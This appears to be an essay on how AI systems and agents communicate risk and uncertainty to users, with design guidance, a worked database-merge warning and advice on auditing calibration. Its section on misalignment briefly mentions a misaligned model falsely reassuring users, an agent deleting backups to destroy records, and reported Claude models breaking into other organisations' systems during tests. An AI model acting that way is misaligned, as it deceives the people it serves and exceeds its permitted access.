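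These documents describe aims, and OpenAI says that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). In March 2026, OpenAI published tests that measure how closely its models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). That same month, it updated a ChatGPT model to give fewer unnecessary caveats, citing user feedback, and in August it added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The two changes are compatible if the removed caveats were uninformative.

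### Precision in the design guides

Microsoft and Google give more practical advice to AI product designers. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the company's guidebook, draws partly on dozens of internal user studies. Google keeps the details private, so outsiders can't judge how strong the studies are.

The chapter calls percentages "risky" because they assume that users understand probability. Someone new to a product may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task. The chapter also asks what a person should do when a system is 85.8% certain instead of 87%. The cost-loss rule gives the same decision in both cases unless the person's threshold for acting lies between a 13% and a 14.2% chance of error.

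Instead of a numerical confidence score, Google PAIR suggests using categories such as high, medium and low, with clear instructions for each, or showing several possible answers so that users rely on their own judgement. Categories remove useless decimals, but they also impose the designer's threshold for when to check. If "high confidence, no need to check" begins at 95%, it misleads anyone for whom a 2% risk of error is worth checking.

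Microsoft advises designers to use more precise numbers to show that a system performs well, and ranges or rounded numbers to show that it may make mistakes. Rounding an uncertain number makes sense, but adding decimals to signal quality is more doubtful, because users of the online cancer calculator remembered and trusted risks less when the numbers had several decimals.

Microsoft lists situations where it is suitable for a system to hedge with words such as "might" or "probably", including when the stakes are low or precise performance metrics are lacking. It also warns that users may not notice these words, and that the words can be too ambiguous to mean anything. This leaves designers without an answer when the stakes are high and there are no metrics, which is usually the case with serious harm from AI.

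### Notices that never change

When ChatGPT was new, it showed users a screen saying that it might "occasionally" produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. In *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?*, Cleaveland and Newman (2023) contrast this with OpenAI's 60-page document on GPT-4's risks, which they thought unlikely to be relevant to an average user. Google disclosed most of the limitations of its chatbot, Bard, only on a page of frequently asked questions. Cleaveland and Newman wanted companies to give people risk information they could act on, and to keep measuring whether it worked.

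A notice that appears with every answer can't help users decide which answers to doubt. Like the forecaster who gives all 200 patients a 40% risk, it would have a c-statistic of 0.50. It might still correct a new user's belief that the chatbot is never wrong, but about 95% of the AI users in Warren and colleagues' survey already verified some answers.

In the experiments on public trust, vague caveats lowered people's trust in sound figures. But participants saw the caveat only once, next to a particular number. A notice that someone has seen under hundreds of answers probably has less effect, whether helpful or harmful.

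Google PAIR illustrates a more useful kind of notice with an imaginary running app. The app tells the runner that it is after 6pm and that its routes don't account for street lights, instead of just saying "Be careful on your evening run". A runner who knows which roads are lit can use that information to choose a route.

### Four ways to handle doubt

An AI system that doubts something could state a probability, say what it hasn't checked, show its sources, or act on the doubt by asking, declining or pausing.

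A probability lets people with different stakes reach different decisions from the same message. If an agent puts the chance of failure at 3%, someone editing a shopping list can ignore the risk, but someone running a payroll can't. Others can also check the agent's estimates against outcomes later. But the estimates deserve only as much trust as that track record supports, and models' stated confidence has often been a poor guide to where they make mistakes.

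A statement such as "I haven't tested whether the backup can be restored" doesn't depend on calibration. A user can check it against the agent's log within minutes, while testing a 3% estimate takes hundreds of cases. It can also prompt the user to supply what is missing. Google PAIR notes that telling people what data a system uses helps them notice when they have important information the system lacks. However, the statement doesn't indicate how large the risk is. An untested backup might mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster or a 1 in 5 chance. A model can also disclose only those omissions it has identified, and if it lists 30 of them, users will treat the list as another routine disclaimer.

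Showing sources means users needn't rely on the AI's assessment of its own reliability. In November 2026 OpenAI released versions of its models for healthcare applications that can search an index of medical evidence and return cited findings, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). But somebody has to read the sources, and the sources have to be independent of the model. Cleaveland and Newman describe a lawyer who tried to verify court cases ChatGPT had given him by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It answered that they were, and he submitted several invented precedents to a court. Sources also help less with predictions, since no document records whether tonight's database change will fail.

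The best argument for having the system act on its doubt is that many people in the health trials received a risk estimate and didn't change their behavior. An agent that makes a backup before changing anything doesn't rely on the user to act on an estimate.

An agent that declines or pauses applies a threshold that the developer chose, and it may do so at the wrong times, as some of the models in Kumaran's study did. Pausing also takes up the user's time. If an agent stops to ask 60 questions during a job and each takes two minutes to answer, the user spends two hours on them.

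These arguments apply to different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Sources suit factual answers that a reader can look up. For actions that can't be undone, simple protective steps are appropriate whatever the estimated risk. The system should give a number when a track record supports it and the user has a real choice to make. It should nearly always include one sentence about the most important thing it didn't check.

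### A 3% chance of losing customer data

Suppose a company asks an agent to merge two tables in its customer database, and the agent puts the chance of losing data at about 3%. A poor message would be:

> Merge ready. Confidence: 97.2%. Data loss is unlikely, but AI can make mistakes. Continue?

The percentage appears without an explanation of what it measures. Some of the chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed thought a confidence score was the share of an answer that was accurate. A manager with 40,000 customers on file who read this percentage the same way would think that about 1,120 records were certain to be lost. In fact there is a 97.2% chance of losing none, and the message doesn't include an estimate of how many might be lost otherwise.

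The decimal place is also unjustified, because estimating a rate near 3% to within a tenth of a percentage point would take more than 100,000 test merges. The word "unlikely" doesn't help, since American intelligence agencies use it for probabilities from 20% to 45%. The user can only choose whether to continue, when the sensible course is to make a backup.

A better message would be:

> This merge will take about an hour, during which it could permanently delete some of your customer records. I expect about 3 of every 100 merges like this one to lose records and the other 97 to lose nothing. Your company counts any risk above 1 in 100 as high. The estimate comes from 400 test merges, 12 of which lost records. With that many tests, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 2 to 5 in 100, and it could be outside that range because none of the tests used your version of the software. I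 haven't checked whether last night's backup can be restored. A new backup takes 10 minutes of your time and should let you recover almost anything the merge deletes. It is worth making if replacing lost records would take you more than about six hours. I won't change anything until you choose to back up and merge, merge now, or cancel.

Most of the evidence for this message comes from medicine, weather forecasts and news, so applying it to an AI agent always involves some inference. The table shows which parts are supported by a finding and which are only inferred.

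| Part of the message | Reason for including it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion within the hour | People fill in a missing event or time span in different ways, as they do with a 30% chance of rain | Finding (weather and medicine) |
| "3 of every 100" | It seems as large as 3%, while "1 in 33" would seem larger | Finding (health risks) |
| "The other 97" | Stating only the harm, or only the chance of avoiding it, can change how large a risk seems | Finding (health risks); giving both as the remedy is inference |
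| "High", with the company's cut-off | It tells people who don't know what is normal how to read the number | Inference; studies of adding words to numbers have had mixed results |
| "2 to 5 in 100" | Ranges usually reduce trust less than vague caveats do | Finding (news statistics) |
| The 400 tests and their limits | A one-off probability is only as good as the record behind it | Inference |
| The unchecked backup | The user may know whether it works | Inference, in line with Google PAIR's advice |
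| The 10-minute precaution | Warnings change behaviour more when people believe that an action will work and that they can do it | Finding (meta-analysis of experiments) |
| The six hours | It turns the probability into a comparison the user can make | Arithmetic; that it helps people decide is inference |

The six hours come from the cost-loss rule. Ten minutes divided by 0.03 is 333 minutes, or about five and a half hours, and the figure rises to just over six if a backup recovers 90% of the loss. For a backup that recovers everything, the threshold would be more than eight hours if the true chance of loss were 2 in 100, and a little over three if it were 5 in 100. A company that would need a week to rebuild its records should make the backup in any of these cases, so the uncertainty in the estimate doesn't affect its decision.

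If the 3% were only the model's guess, the message should include the sentence "This is my own guess, and I have no record of similar merges to check it against." It should also leave out the range, because there would be no data to calculate it from.

The estimate also covers only one merge. If the company runs one every week and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.97⁵², or about 79%. A user who sees a separate message each week may never realise this. An agent that knows the merge is a weekly job should also give the yearly figure and suggest automatic backups.

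In many companies, even the better message would be too long and unnecessary. If the agent already has permission to make backups, and making one harms nobody, it should make the backup, test that it can be restored, merge the tables and report what it did. If the precaution has a real downside, such as taking the company's shop offline for an hour, the user should decide.

### When a user asks whether the model is misaligned

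A user might instead ask how likely the model is to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users don't want. This question lacks three of the four parts of a risk estimate. Misalignment isn't an event, so the user could mean a lie in this conversation, sabotage at work or a part in some later catastrophe. The question also has no time span. It has no obvious reference class either, because nobody has a set of comparable models known to be aligned or misaligned.

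If an AI system estimated one of its own risks at 2.3%, the figure would look calculated, but no track record could show that it was more accurate than 0.1% or 20%.

Refusing to answer would be wrong too, since some relevant facts are public. Claude, for example, could reply:

> I can't give you a reliable probability, because there is no record of outcomes to check it against. My reassurance is weak evidence, because a misaligned model would probably reassure you too. Anthropic, which trained me and has an interest in the answer, raised its rating of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. It has also reported cases of Claude models breaking into other organisations' systems during tests. If you are deciding what to let me do, I suggest giving me access only to what the task needs and keeping backups that I can't delete.

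The reply repeats Anthropic's word, "low", without converting it to a number. If Claude turned "low" into "about 1%", users would take the figure for Anthropic's estimate, when Claude had made it up. The reply also mentions that Anthropic has an interest in the answer. If outsiders have reviewed a rating, the model should mention the review and its limits, such as whether the reviewers saw only the developer's evidence.

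Estimates about AI in general need even more care. The 5% median from Grace, Stewart and colleagues' survey of AI researchers would not answer a user who asked about this particular model. If the user asked about AI in general, the model could give the figure with its source, date and question wording, and add that a narrower question produced a higher median.

Numbers can inform a user about misalignment when they describe a defined behaviour in a defined setting. One example is how often newer Claude models were willing to take a severely harmful action when Anthropic recreated its worst incident. Another is the upper limit on the rate of harm, calculated from a series of tests in which no harm occurred. The AI system must tell the user that neither number is the probability that the model is misaligned, because a reader could easily mistake either for that probability.

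For many everyday decisions, this probability wouldn't matter much even if someone knew it. Suppose misalignment added 0.1 percentage points to the 3% chance that the database merge destroys data. The backup would then be worth making if replacing the records took more than 5 hours 23 minutes, instead of 5 hours 33 minutes. But misalignment does change which precautions work. A backup stored anywhere protects against a mistake, but an agent trying to destroy the records might delete the backup too, so the copy has to be kept where the agent can't reach it.

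A model can be more useful by volunteering bad news. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec tells OpenAI's models to flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight. Such a flag gives people something specific to investigate, so it is useful even from a model whose general reassurances are worth little.

### Warnings that people stop reading

One objection is that people will soon click through the messages without reading them. If so, fewer warnings could prevent more harm. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, of which 50 have a 10% chance of losing data and 950 have a 0.1% chance, so about six changes would cause a loss on average. If it warns about all of them and the user reads one warning in ten, the warnings prevent at most 0.6 losses on average. If it warns about only the 50 riskier changes and the user reads eight in ten, the warnings prevent at most four. These reading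 rates are invented for illustration.

This solution works only if the agent can tell which changes are risky. If its estimates sort the changes no better than chance, dropping 95% of the warnings also drops about 95% of the useful ones. A developer that wants to show fewer warnings therefore has to test first how well the estimates separate risky changes from safe ones.

In the hurricane studies, people who had evacuated unnecessarily were about as likely as others to leave the next time, which is a little reassuring. But a household receives an evacuation order perhaps a few times in a lifetime, and an agent may ask for permission several times an hour. It would be safer to assume that users' attention is limited, and to ask only when their answer could change what happens.

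### Checking the developer's numbers

Developers also have a stake in the risk estimates, and can mislead customers even with calibrated ones. Outside auditing could address this well for common failures if the auditor controls the right things.

The agent would have to record each probability before it starts a task, so nobody can revise it later. Someone other than the developer should define failure and grade the results, because a company could improve its score by counting deleted records as losses but not corrupted ones. The auditor should also choose the tasks, or sample them at random from real use, and compare failure rates across types of task. Otherwise a company that gives every task the same average figure will pass. The audit should also cover the message users see, since a calibrated 3% risk of loss can reach them as "97% safe".

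The rarer the failure, the more cases an auditor needs to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true failure rate is twice the stated one.

| Stated chance of failure | True chance | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | About 320 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | About 10 million |

A busy company could supply 320 merges in a few weeks. Ten million cases can't be collected for most kinds of serious harm, and it would be dangerous to try. For those risks an auditor can only examine the argument behind the estimate, as METR did with Anthropic's. This can expose unsupported claims but can't show that the estimate is right. Users also get less assurance from an audit if its terms let the developer silence the auditor, as Anthropic could have silenced METR in August.

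### When the AI becomes the trusted voice

The better database message tells the user that a backup is worth making if replacing the records would take more than about six hours, but it doesn't recommend making one. The user judges whether replacing them would take that long. An agent that said "I recommend a backup" would probably get more people to make one, but some would stop reading at the recommendation. An AI that gives good advice every day could gain the authority that urologists had over the men with prostate cancer, and would then apply its developer's thresholds to millions of decisions.

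There is still a good case for making a recommendation. Some users don't know how to weigh a 3% risk and will ask for advice, as some of those men did. An adviser who gives only probabilities to someone who wants help is leaving them alone with the problem more than respecting their judgement.

In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, such as regret over an angry email, but should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. That seems right for choices that depend on taste or values. It is less convincing when a mistake would harm other people, such as the customers in the database, who have no say in the decision.

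If the user wants a recommendation, the agent can first ask about the stakes and then explain how the answer led to its advice: "You said it would take a week to replace these records, so I would make the backup. If you have a recent copy somewhere else, I wouldn't." This lets the user notice and correct a misunderstanding that "back up first" alone would hide. The explanation takes only one sentence, so it is worth including even without trial evidence that it works, but whether it reduces blind deference to an AI is an open question.

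### Vivid formats

An agent could also show customers' names vanishing from the screen one by one. This would probably persuade more people to make a backup than "3 of every 100" does, whether or not they need one. Designers already consider such effects. Google PAIR says that explanations can "encourage users to trust an output more or less", depending on the situation and the consequences. Google PAIR wants that trust to be appropriate, but the same technique works for a company with other aims.

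A developer could test whether people can still tell risks apart by showing the animation to two groups of users, one facing a loss in 3 of every 100 merges and the other in 3 of every 10,000. If both groups make backups equally often, they are responding to the animation rather than to the probability.

The developer should also choose the format before it knows whether the estimate will favor it, and use that format for every risk of the same kind. If a company uses an animation to show the risk of declining its paid backup service but puts the risk from its own agent in small grey type, it is steering its customers, even if both probabilities are correct.
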